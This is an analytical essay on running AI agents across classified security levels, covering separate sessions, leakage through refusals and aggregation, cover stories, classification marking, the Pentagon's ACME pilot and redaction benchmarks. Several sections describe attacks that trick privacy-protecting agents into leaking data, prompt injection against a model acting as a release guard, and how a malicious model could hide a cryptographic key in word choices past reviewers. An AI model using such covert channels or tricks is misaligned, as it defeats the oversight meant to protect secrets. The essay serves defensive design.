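Under Bell-LaPadula, an agent that has read the Secret row may not answer the clerk, even if she asks about something else, because its context label is now Secret. To answer her, the system has to start a separate session whose maximum level is Unclassified. That session reads only what the clerk may read, so it can report what it finds without concealing anything. Depending on what the officer left there, it finds "Cyprus", "restricted" or nothing. According to Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, most government systems now run at a single level, so the clerk's session would often be on a different network anyway.

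The two sessions may use copies of the same model, but they must not share a context, memories or a cache.

A drawback of this design is that the clerk's agent can't warn her if she is about to send a repair crew to Cyprus to meet a ship that will never arrive. An agent at Secret may read her plan and alert the officer, who must then decide whether to correct the Unclassified record, give her some other reason to cancel the trip, or let the crew go.

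A cleared agent also needs to know which version of a record to believe. Blaustein and colleagues describe a database language in which a user can ask for the destination "believed by" users at a particular level. An agent helping the officer could use such a query to find out which destination the clerk believes, without mistaking it for the true one.

### What an agent gives away by keeping quiet

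If one agent served everybody and was instructed not to reveal Secret material to the clerk, it would have to avoid revealing that material through anything it did, including its refusals.

Suppose the agent truthfully denies wrong guesses but refuses to comment on right ones. The clerk asks whether Ship 7 is going to Cyprus, and the agent says no. She asks about Iran, and it says that it can't discuss the matter, so she can infer that the ship is going there. With a list of 1,000 ports, she can ask whether the destination is in the first half, keep halving the remaining list in the same way, and find the port in about ten questions.

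Omissions work in the same way. If the agent writes a weekly summary of every ship and leaves out Ship 7, the gap shows readers where to look. So can a change of tone. Suppose the agent gives a hedged answer 30% of the time when a ship has a secret cargo and 10% of the time when it doesn't. One hedged answer proves little. But if the clerk asks 20 times in fresh sessions and gets six hedged answers, the odds of a secret cargo rise by a factor of

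(0.30/0.10)⁶ × (0.70/0.90)¹⁴ ≈ 22

If the user first thought there was a 50% chance of a secret cargo, she should now be about 96% sure of it, assuming the answers are independent, even though the agent never mentioned missiles.

Totals that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. If the clerk may ask for the total weight of cargo on ten ships, and then for the total on nine of them, she can subtract to find the weight on the tenth. A filter that checks each answer separately would pass both totals.

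A refusal reveals nothing about a particular ship if the agent follows a rule that doesn't depend on the secret, such as refusing to give the destination of any navy ship. However, the agent then withholds harmless destinations too. An Unclassified session can apply such a rule reliably because it has no access to secrets that could change its answers.

### How often do models reveal what they should withhold?

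*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well instructions protect private information. The agents were personal assistants with access to facts such as someone's mental health diagnosis. Another party, with no right to those facts, tried to get them through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2, and had a second model judge what leaked.

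The main instruction they tested came from earlier research, which had improved it over several rounds of simulated attacks. It told the agent to check who was asking, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for a reply. Shim and colleagues devised three ways around it:

- In the first, the attacker shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its section. The agent treats this as joint work instead of a request for information.
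- In the second, the attacker lists true and false facts and asks the agent to delete the errors. Whatever the agent leaves on the list is true.
- In the third, the attacker asks by email for a reply of one word, "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with the instruction | Sensitive items leaked with an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
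| Deleting errors | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Two older attacks had obtained only 1.9% and 3.0% of the items against the same instruction. Further refinement barely helped, and the next version still leaked 39.7% to 69.7% under the new attacks. An earlier, simpler version had leaked less than either, at 13.3% to 54.7%. The instruction had been strengthened against known attacks, but it still relied on the model to notice that someone was asking for a secret.

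The outside check is FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues built. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call that would send or share something, and tracks which private records the agent has read. If the recipient is not authorised, a separate model compares the outgoing text with those records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip this check because the agent does not decide when it runs.

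FlowSeal still falls short of Bell-LaPadula, because the separate model acts as a trusted subject and can make mistakes. Shim and colleagues also tried replacing the model's judgment with a fixed rule that blocked everything to unauthorised recipients. With that rule, leakage in the shared-document attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, compared with 72.4% under the full system. One would expect this when a single agent reads everything and then talks to everyone. The researchers designed the harmless tasks to need no sensitive information, so a separate session without the private records could have attempted all of them.

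FlowSeal also often withheld information that it should have shared. In a test where the person concerned would consent if asked, agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the requested items, while agents with four other defenses shared 61% to 86%.

These rates come from private data and models well behind the current frontier, so they don't predict how often a new model would reveal a military secret. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than DeepSeek in the shared-document attack. A stronger model might recognise all three tricks, but the attack that asks it to delete errors from a list would still be hard to handle. Deleting the errors would reveal which entries are true, and refusing only when the list contains a true secret would reveal that it contains one. An Unclassified session could do the task honestly, because it would check the list only against Unclassified records.

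### Should an agent tell cover stories?

The military case for cover stories is that answering "classified" can itself be dangerous. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives the example of a plane that carries weapons but is recorded as carrying food. If the record listed no cargo, an uncleared user might look into the flight. Blaustein and colleagues add that ground staff may watch the loading and know the cargo's size and weight, and will wonder what it is unless someone gives them an explanation.

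A cover story has to fit everything else its readers can find out. In one example from the NSA article, an Unclassified record lists a reconnaissance flight as a supply mission. But other Unclassified tables give the flight's pilot, the pilot's organisation and the kind of mission that organisation flies, so a reader can work out the truth.

A cover story can even supply the clue a reader needs to infer the secret. In the article's example, an organisation's specialty, Russian, is Confidential. The Unclassified record gives the specialty as "language" but includes the organisation's real phone number. A reader can use that number and the phone book to find the organisation's employees, then learn from education records that they studied Russian. An uncleared agent could follow such links across thousands of records, so a cover story that would satisfy a busy clerk may fail against the agent.

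"Language", however, is a true but less precise answer. The article also mentions telling a Confidential user that a plane carries equipment and a Top Secret user that it carries electronic equipment. A less precise truth satisfies some curiosity without giving anyone a false fact to plan with, so an agent should choose it first whenever it is enough.

AI developers' published rules generally let a model withhold information but not give a cover story. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, including through technically true but misleading statements. Claude may decline to share information, but should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default not mislead users, and should refuse requests for confidential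 material without confirming or denying its contents. These rules are compatible with the British answer, but they conflict with an instruction to tell the clerk that Ship 7 is going to Cyprus when the agent knows that it isn't. Anthropic wrote its constitution for models on general release, so a specialised military model could have different rules.

Separate sessions avoid much of this conflict. If an officer writes the cover story into the Unclassified record, the clerk's agent repeats it in good faith, as a human colleague at her level would. The officer is responsible for the deception, and nobody has to train a model to lie to its own side. Such training would be risky even if commanders approved every lie, because users could not tell an authorised deception from an unauthorised one. A model that invented its own stories would also have to keep them consistent across all sessions and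 users.

The clerk is still deceived, and so is any software that relies on her records. A supply agent might order fuel in Cyprus, and a planning agent might count Ship 7 among the vessels available there. Biba's rules can't protect them. The cover story deserves a low integrity label, but showing that label to Unclassified users would reveal that the story is false. The false record therefore has to look as trustworthy to them as the true ones.

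Only people and agents at Secret can track the damage cover stories do. They could keep a Secret list of every cover story, with the officer who approved it and the date it ends. An agent at that level could then search Unclassified plans for anything that depends on one. It should report what it finds to the officer, not to the clerk.

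## Who classifies and marks what an agent writes?

Separate sessions protect Ship 7's cargo only if every record has the right label, and an agent that writes reports keeps adding records. A monitor can automatically give each new report the agent's context label, but American classification rules require a named person to judge what the text reveals.

### Original and derivative classification

The rules for classifying and marking come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises. *Classified National Security Information* (2022), Part 2001 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the details, and the Defense Department adds manuals for its own staff. The order and Part 2001 were still in use in August 2026, when the Air Force listed them among the rules its new marking software would have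 to manage, as IC News reported in *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and officials who hold written delegations may make it. They must be able to identify or describe the harm that disclosure would do: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. They also set a date or event for declassification. For example, an admiral with this authority makes an original classification by deciding that Ship 7's missile cargo is Secret.

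Derivative classification applies such a decision to a new document. A staff officer who mentions the cargo in a briefing needs no special authority, but has to mark that part of the briefing Secret. The officer can take the mark from the source or from a classification guide, which lists the sensitive facts about a subject and sets a level and duration for each. The order's definition covers paraphrasing, restating and "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and most of what an agent does with secret reports fits that definition.

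An agent may also reach a conclusion that none of its sources contains. If the user thinks it needs classification but has no authority to classify it, she must protect it and send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide. This works for an occasional discovery, but an agent could produce dozens of such conclusions in a day.

When an official has significant doubt about whether to classify something, the order requires leaving it unclassified. If the doubt is between two levels, the official must choose the lower. The high-water mark instead gives whatever an agent writes the highest level of anything the agent has read, even when a lower level might be right.

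### Marking a three-paragraph summary

In classified American documents, each paragraph starts with a portion mark, such as (U), (S) or (TS), that gives the paragraph's level. A banner line at the top and bottom of each page gives the highest level of anything in the document.

Suppose the analyst from the weather example asks her agent for a summary with one paragraph from each of its three sources. This example omits compartments, though a real intercept would probably have some.

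| Part of the summary | Source | Correct mark | Mark from the context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's forecast for the whole coast | Public weather report | (U) | (TS) |
| Fuel stocks at the depot | Secret table of supplies | (S) | (TS) |
| Date of the enemy landing | Top Secret intercept | (TS) | (TS) |
| Banner | All three | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |

The banner is the same either way, so automatic marking causes harm only when someone reuses a paragraph. With the correct marks, the analyst can copy the first two paragraphs into a Secret briefing for a colleague. If all three are marked (TS), an authorized official must first decide to downgrade those two. Label creep also spreads to later reports, since any report that borrows the forecast becomes Top Secret.

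The summary also has to identify the person who applied the marks, list the sources, and show when it may be declassified. If the supply table is due for declassification in 2036 and the intercept in 2051, the summary takes the later date. Software can reliably work out that date. The source list is harder, because neither the monitor nor the model can reliably tell which documents the agent used. The monitor might list 100 documents for three paragraphs, most of them irrelevant.

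A portion mark describes what a reader could learn from a paragraph, while a context label describes what could have influenced the agent as it wrote. The analyst could therefore read all three sources and still mark her own forecast (U).

Builders can make the two kinds of marking agree by giving each paragraph to a separate agent that sees only one source. Each context label then matches the correct portion mark, provided the analyst sets the three tasks herself rather than through an agent that has read the intercept. A sentence comparing the fuel stocks with the landing date would be Top Secret in any case, so an agent that has read everything can write it. The order already encourages human writers to do something similar where practicable, by putting a small amount of classified information in an addendum and leaving the main document unclassified.

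### Secrets made from unclassified facts

Labels taken from sources can also be too low. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. Suppose one public notice closes a berth on Thursday, another advertises for 40 interpreters, and a third cancels leave on a hospital ship. Each notice is harmless alone, but a summary that combines them could expose a planned landing.

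The join of their labels is

Unclassified ⊕ Unclassified ⊕ Unclassified = Unclassified

and no cleverer formula would help. Any rule that looks only at source labels receives the same three labels for these notices as for three football results. It must therefore classify both summaries or neither.

Trusted Solaris offered a partial solution to this. Oracle's documentation describes composite words, markings that appear when two other markings are combined in one label. An administrator could assign separate markings to berth closures and interpreter contracts, and define a composite that warns of the combination. But somebody has to foresee each dangerous pair, and 1,000 kinds of fact make 499,500 pairs. The combined label also always takes the higher of the two input levels, so the composite could warn a reader but could not raise two Unclassified facts to Secret.

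Detecting a compilation requires knowing what the facts reveal together, and that knowledge is often secret. An Unclassified agent that collects the three notices cannot recognise that they reveal the landing. A checker with information about the landing has to run at a higher level. It should report to a cleared officer, as should the agent that looks for plans built on cover stories.

The problem is old, but agents make it more pressing because people often ask them to find connections between documents, which is what makes a compilation dangerous.

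### The Pentagon's classification pilot

Lawrence and Vincent's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of automated classification on October 5, 2026. The department is to begin a small deployment within six months, using a set of AI-aided Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. Federal News Network reported the rollout on November 24 in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

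In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems and delay the release of information to the public. An Air Force notice to suppliers in August had described hundreds of officials with original classification authority working with old software, and listed outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The Pentagon has wanted such a tool since at least 2018, when Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* described a search for software that would help choose a document's classification level, redact it for readers with less access, and stop people from sharing it wrongly.

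Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence and Vincent that the complaints about over-classification were justified and that automation could help. He thought most information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worried that AI could misclassify documents faster than people do, that nobody would catch an error before a document was shared, and that an adversary could then obtain the document from an ally with weaker security. He also raised the compilation problem, since faster declassification gives an adversary more fragments to combine. He questioned the pilot's short timetable as well.

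ACME's role depends on what "authoritative reference" means in practice. If ACME stores decisions that officials have made, it is a searchable classification guide and could make derivative marks more consistent. If it makes the decisions itself, it conflicts with the executive order, which defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing". A deputy secretary's memo cannot change that definition, though a new executive order could.

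Even if ACME only stored human decisions, it would concentrate risk. A wrong entry in a single reference could mislabel documents across the whole department, whereas one official's mistake now affects only the documents that rely on that official's guide. An attacker would gain more from altering one entry than from stealing one file. In Biba's terms, the reference needs the highest integrity level in the system, and no agent that reads untrusted material should be able to change it.

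### How accurate are people and models?

The case for automation would be easier to judge with a reliable estimate of how often human classifiers make mistakes. Lawrence and Vincent's account of the Air Force notice gives no figure for the notice's "high error rates". Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, applied machine learning to nearly a million State Department cables and found hundreds wrongly recorded as unclassified. These examples prove that such errors happen but don't establish an error rate, and some may be clerical slips rather than bad judgments.

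More figures exist for software. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 16,000 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The models only had to separate sensitive cables from the rest. The best, a small language model called BERT, was right 89.1% of the time and found 86.7% of the sensitive cables.

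Many of the cables still had marks such as "(S)" in their text, which Zainab and colleagues removed before the main test. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.3% on the cleaned ones. They treat the higher score as an illusion, and it does overstate how well the model judges content. But derivative classification mostly involves reading existing marks. The two scores suggest that software will do much better at carrying marks forward than at deciding what to mark.

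Assigning exact levels is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton (2025) trained models on declassified government documents at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their best approach identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. They caution that the training set was small and the human labels were uncertain. If people set the labels too high, a model trained on them will learn to do the same, and its errors will be scored as correct when the test labels are also too high.

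*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 synthetic documents in seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and confidential material. Prompted commercial models scored 75.4% to 79.9%, and an open model fine-tuned for the task scored 95.0%. The open model had scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, which suggests that the prompt and the categories contributed as much to the commercial models' low scores as limits in understanding did. Over half the fine-tuning data was also synthetic, so the fine-tuned model had been trained on material similar to the test documents. It scored 93.8% on 500 documents from outside sources.

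These results are weak evidence about current agents. BERT dates from 2018, Dobrovolskyi's categories are not classification levels, and none of the tests gave a model the marked sources and relevant guide that a human derivative classifier has. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest supplying official guidance as the next step. A frontier model given both the sources and the guide might do far better at portion marks, though it would still face the compilation problem whenever the guide didn't address it.

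### Can an agent be a derivative classifier?

The order's text suggests that only people can apply classification marks. It applies to "persons" who summarize classified information or apply marks, and requires the document to identify each of them by name and position or by a personal identifier. They must take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification, or lose their authority to apply marks. Original classifiers must train every year. Government employees and contractors who negligently break the rules face sanctions from a reprimand to suspension without pay or dismissal. The U.S. Air Force's edition of the Defense Department manual likewise applies to civilian employees, uniformed members and some contractor staff.

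The order defines an "automated information system" as hardware or software that creates or processes information, among other things, and gives such systems no power to classify. One could still argue that an agent can be a classifier, because the order never defines "person", an agency could issue an agent an identifier, and copying a mark from a guide takes little discretion. The sanctions are the stronger objection to this argument. An agent can't lose pay, and withdrawing its authority after a pattern of errors would mean withdrawing every copy of the same model, perhaps from hundreds of offices at once.

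The better reading is that the agent drafts the marks and its user is the derivative classifier. This is fair to her when she reads a three-paragraph summary and knows the sources, but much less fair when the agent works overnight and leaves her 200 reports, each with her name already on it. She may well be negligent if she approves them unread, and the agent has saved her little time if she reads them all.

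The reviewer would have fewer reports to check if protection and marking were separate, as on compartmented workstations. A report that stays in the agent's own workspace keeps its context label and needs no portion marks, and most of the 200 reports may never leave it. Before a report is filed or sent to another reader, a named person reviews the marks the agent proposes. For each paragraph, the agent should show the source passage or guide entry behind the mark, so the reviewer can check the reasoning without repeating the research.

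### Marking too high or too low

According to an Army tutorial quoted in Aftergood's *Army Presents Standard Classification Methodology* (2006), marking information too high costs money and slows operations, while marking it too low can expose secrets. Concern about over-classification led Congress to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*).

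Researchers weigh the errors differently. *Automated U.S Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (2017) treats every class as equally important, to balance risk against convenience. Zainab and colleagues consider a missed secret much worse than a false alarm. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, software should choose the higher mark whenever the probability that the text needs it exceeds

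1/(1 + k)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the software will mark a lot of harmless text.

False alarms are also common because most text is harmless. Zainab and colleagues' figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive cables. About half of their collection was sensitive. If only 50 of an office's 1,000 documents were sensitive, BERT would miss about 7 of them at the same error rates and wrongly flag about 77 harmless documents, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The false alarms would do more total harm than the misses unless each miss did at least 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

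An official can lower a mark later, but nobody can recall a leaked secret, which is the usual argument for marking high. The argument holds for any single document, but a backlog of 140 million pages suggests that later review often doesn't happen, and meanwhile other documents inherit the mark. Over-marking can also lead to deaths if an ally does not receive a warning in time because someone marked it too high to share.

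The safest compromise for an agent is to restrict access to its draft more tightly than may be necessary until a person has checked it, and then to mark each paragraph by its content, as the order requires.

Agencies can already check how well this works, because the order requires them to regularly inspect representative samples of their original and derivative classification decisions and to report to ISOO every year. In the ACME pilot, two trained people could mark the same sample independently, without seeing the software's marks. Their disagreements would provide the human error rate that is missing from the case for automation, and a fair standard for judging the software.

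## Can a language model be trusted to release information to a lower level?

Accurate marking prevents some over-classification, but much intelligence is Top Secret for good reason, and many of the people who need it hold lower clearances. Suppose an intercepted call reveals that the enemy will land at the northern port on Thursday at 4:10 a.m. The officer defending the port holds only a Secret clearance. He needs to know the place and the day, but not that anyone intercepted a call. If only four enemy officers knew the exact time, including it in his orders could expose the source if the enemy captured them.

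Someone therefore has to write a version fit for Secret readers, and the system has to release it. Every working multilevel system needs this downgrading. Wiseman and Whittaker add in *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems* that users also need it to correct label creep.

### From human reviewers to guards

The simplest method is for a person to read the document and decide whether to release it. A guard, a device that passes or blocks messages between two levels, can automate part of this work. According to *Multilevel Security*, the mail guards that ran on SCOMP typically let mail go up but not down, so they didn't have to judge what was safe to release. The Command and Control Guard, which ran on SCOMP's successor, had to handle downward release because American planners draw up troop movements at a high level and later send parts of the plan to lower levels as orders. It checked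 the content of each record before releasing or blocking it.

The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) describes Radiant Mercury, a more widely used guard with more than 420 listed sites. The guard could remove sensitive parts from formatted data and downgrade the rest automatically, but it needed "a reliable human reviewer" for images and other nonstandard files. A patent application, *Automatic information sanitizer* (2002), describes a similar program that applies stored rules to each message, so that the recipient gets only the authorised part.

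Such rules work because the format fixes where each piece of information appears. If a sensor's name is always in the sixth field, a program can delete that field. In a written report, the name could appear anywhere, or a reader could work it out from other details.

In Australia, a "trustworthy source" must still review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system, under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026). Manual exports also need a keyword search, and staff must fully check the transfer logs at least once a month. A trustworthy source can be a person or a service, provided the chief information security officer has approved it, so the wording could allow a language model. But the September edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), makes "human users" accountable for the transfers they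 perform, where the June rules used the word "users".

### Purple Penelope's bet on accountability

In the 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence built a prototype called Purple Penelope, which left downgrading decisions to its users. It added labels to Windows NT and showed the marking of the selected text in a stripe across the top of the screen. Labels rose under the high-water mark rule, but users could lower them whenever they liked. When a user copied a file from her private store to the shared one, she had to confirm the label through a trusted path. The system also kept a copy of every shared file, even after someone deleted the original.

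Wiseman and Whittaker, who describe the project, argue that this gives up less protection than it seems to. Systems with strict labels also let users downgrade files, and their logs usually record a downgraded file's name but not its contents. In their example, a log shows that an employee read Secret plans in the morning, wrote an expenses claim in the afternoon, downgraded it, printed it and deleted it. An honest employee and a spy who had pasted the plans into the claim would leave the same log entries, so telling them apart would require a copy of the printed document.

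Pomeroy and Wiseman (1998) say in *Private Desktops and Shared Store* that labels prevent accidental compromise and that other measures must defend against other kinds of compromise. One of the people who wrote the policy told Ross Anderson that they accepted they could not stop a determined leaker, but "we just want to make sure we arrest the right person for it."

The assumption was reasonable for vetted staff who could lose their careers and their freedom. Wiseman and Whittaker call the prototype remarkably successful, but they give no figures on how often users confirmed a wrong label.

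This approach is less likely to work for agents. Nobody can arrest a language model, so any punishment falls on the user who approved its draft. The confirmation also worked partly because a Trojan horse that tried to send a message would trigger a request the user had not expected. But when she has asked an agent for a Secret version of a report, she expects the request. *Multilevel Security* warns that a clever program could attach classified material to something the user does want to release, and an agent has that opportunity in every draft. Keeping an archive of released documents is still worthwhile, because investigators could compare each release with what the agent had read.

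### Could a model be the trusted subject?

A more ambitious plan would let a model read the Top Secret report and release a Secret version without anyone checking it. The model would then be a trusted subject that decides what crosses between levels so, like a reference monitor, it should check every release, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse fully.

Builders can meet the first demand with ordinary software that sends every outgoing document through the model and blocks all other routes.

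Tampering is harder to rule out. Operators can stop anyone from changing the model's weights, but a prompt injection could still change what it releases. For example, a captured document could contain an instruction to leave a certain name in the Secret version. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a second model used as a monitor would still be vulnerable to text written to exploit gaps in its reasoning. It also cites attacks that got past both a model and its guard.

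A model clearly fails the third demand. Even a small one has billions of learned numbers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a model as a probabilistic reference monitor, with no specification that anyone could prove it meets.

A human reviewer fails this test too, and a good forger may fool her. Agencies accept her because they have vetted her and can hold her responsible. Her mistakes also affect only the documents she handles, while a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy. Still, there would be a serious argument for using models if they made far fewer mistakes than people.

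### How often models leave secrets in

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested models on 514 texts, including 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. They wrote policies on what to protect and listed the facts that a reader could infer from each text. One model rewrote each text to comply with the policies, and another judged which facts a reader could still infer from the result.

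After two rounds of rewriting, GPT-5 mini removed 80.9% of the prohibited facts, the highest share, but it kept only 37.6% of the permitted ones. Deleting sensitive words without rewriting the text left 48% to 64% of prohibited facts in place, depending on the model. Rewriting can also introduce invented facts, and one in an order to troops could do as much harm as a leak. In a separate check, 3.4% of the facts in GPT-4.1's rewrites had no support in the originals.

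In October, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) reported results for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark in *Surprise Masking*, an OpenAI paper. They first removed facts with disputed or poorly supported labels, leaving 3,850 prohibited facts and 2,191 permitted ones.

| Rewriting method | Prohibited facts missed | Permitted facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no example | 23.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one example | 18.5% | 66.0% |
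| GPT-5.5, set to catch as much as possible | 6.9% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, seven rounds | 8.5% | 41.4% |

The most cautious setting still left about 266 prohibited facts in 513 documents and removed half of the facts readers were allowed to know. GPT-5.5 improved on the much older GPT-4.1 mini mainly by keeping more of the permitted facts. The difference in how many prohibited facts the two models missed is too small to mean much, because the judge wrongly counted 3.4% of prohibited facts as removed from unedited documents.

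Models do better in tests of easier tasks. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a small model trained for redaction caught over 95% of sensitive instances. That figure measures how many passages matched a reference redaction, and doesn't account for facts that a reader could work out from the remaining text.

Indirect clues are harder to remove. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found this by testing whether an attacker could identify people from anonymised text. Tyagi and colleagues ran 200 of the benchmark's transcripts through OpenAI's filter for personal data, and the attacker still identified 52% of the people. Their most thorough rewriting method cut this to 5%. Intelligence sources face the same danger, since the exact time of a landing may identify the person whose call was intercepted.

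People may be no better than models at redaction. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human participants on 48 documents containing personal information, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary redactions. Frontier models averaged 0.81 and people 0.77. The participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of clear-cut redactions, but on only 47.7% of those that depended on context. Decisions about releasing intelligence often depend on context, so some of a model's apparent misses might be cases where two officers would disagree.

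None of these tests used classified reports, trained release officers or an official classification guide. A newer model with the right guide might miss far fewer facts, but even the lowest miss rate in the table is much too high for releasing Top Secret material without review. Jeon and colleagues warn against fully automated redaction in high-stakes work without rigorous human oversight.

### Why careful reading is not enough

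A careful reader may catch an honest mistake, but a malicious or manipulated model could hide information where no reader would notice it. Suppose a page has 300 places where either of two wordings would do. The model could then write 2³⁰⁰ versions of the page with the same meaning, and its choice of version could carry 300 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key. A reviewer who reads for meaning would have no reason to reject any version.

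This calculation shows how much a page could carry, not that any model has used one this way. But Bell-LaPadula assumes that an untrusted program will leak whatever it can. Neither more careful reading nor a more accurate model would reduce the number of acceptable wordings, though a more accurate model would make fewer accidental mistakes. Wiseman and Whittaker similarly considered checks on material moving from high to low in ordinary systems ineffective, because its information content is very hard to assess, even for people.

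### Safer ways to release information

The alternative is to limit what the model can send. The table shows the most information a malicious model could pass under four arrangements, not counting what it could signal through the timing of its messages.

| Arrangement | What a malicious model could pass | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A form with a few permitted values | A few bits per form | Readers learn nothing the form has no box for |
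| Approved fields that a program copies from a database | Nothing, if no model fills in or selects the records | Readers lose everything written as prose |
| A model proposes facts and an officer decides | Whatever the choice and phrasing of the facts can carry | The officer's time, and much of the nuance |
| A limit on total output | No more than the limit | Urgent reports may have to wait |

Suppose a warning form has 8 kinds of event, 32 areas and 16 dates. It allows 8 × 32 × 16 = 4,096 different warnings, so each one carries at most 12 bits. A model would need at least 22 forms to leak a 256-bit key, and many of those warnings would probably be false, which people would notice. An officer at a port could learn from the form that a landing is expected there on Thursday, but not that the enemy is short of fuel, unless the designers had included an option for that.

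Copying approved fields is safer still, because an ordinary program can do it without a model. This works well for ship positions or fuel stocks. But many intelligence reports are prose, and if a model turns the prose into records, the model again determines what goes into each field.

When a report needs prose, the Top Secret model can propose a list of short factual statements, and a cleared officer can approve or reject each one. A second model, which runs at Secret and sees only the approved list, then writes the report. The first model's wording doesn't reach the reader directly, and the second model has no Top Secret text to hide in the report. The first model could still leak information through its choice of facts, their order and their phrasing. Sorting the list and using standard phrases would reduce this risk, but the report would be blander and may lose an analyst's careful statement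 of doubt.

For simple facts, a small program could replace the officer. It might check that a place name is on an approved list and that the date doesn't include an exact time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting input that fails explicit criteria instead of trying to clean it, and the same rule suits a guard. If Australia's rules allow a service to authorise exports, a program like this is a much better choice than a language model.

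A limit on total output works best with fixed forms, where the number of bits is easy to count. At ten warnings a day, the form above could carry at most 120 bits a day, so a 256-bit key could not fully leak before the third day. Nobody knows how to measure the leak accurately for free text, though *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests research on estimating how much an output reveals about each input. A limit also treats all bits as equally harmful, so it can protect a long key but not a one-bit secret, such as whether the landing is a feint.

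A language model can also serve as an extra check if it can reject drafts but not approve them alone. It may flag a name or an odd detail that an officer missed, and its mistakes would delay reports rather than leak them.

The form is enough for the warning to the port, so no model needs to write any text that the officer there will read. A ten-page assessment of the enemy's intentions will not fit on any form. If it has to go to Secret readers, a person should decide which facts to release and be accountable for that decision.

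## Should each classified network have its own model, or can one agent work across them?

The US Defense Department already separates its language models by classification level. GenAI.mil, the portal it opened to staff and contractors in December 2025, handles only unclassified work. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three run at Impact Level 5, the department's highest grade for cloud systems that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The portal could serve much of the department's work, since the vast majority of military work is unclassified, according to Fortune (2026).

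Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. On May 1 the Pentagon announced that companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could deploy their AI at both levels, and by the end of the day the list had grown to eight companies. The Pentagon did not say when staff could start using the models. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reported that the models would be available through GenAI.mil, but the portal was still unclassified in September.

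Before these agreements, Anthropic's Claude ran on classified networks as part of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, until a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September.

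### Agents on military networks

Reports seem to conflict on whether users can build agents on GenAI.mil. In May the department said users had deployed thousands of autonomous agents there, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). In July the portal's task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents. But in September an official told Vincent, "I can't build agents."

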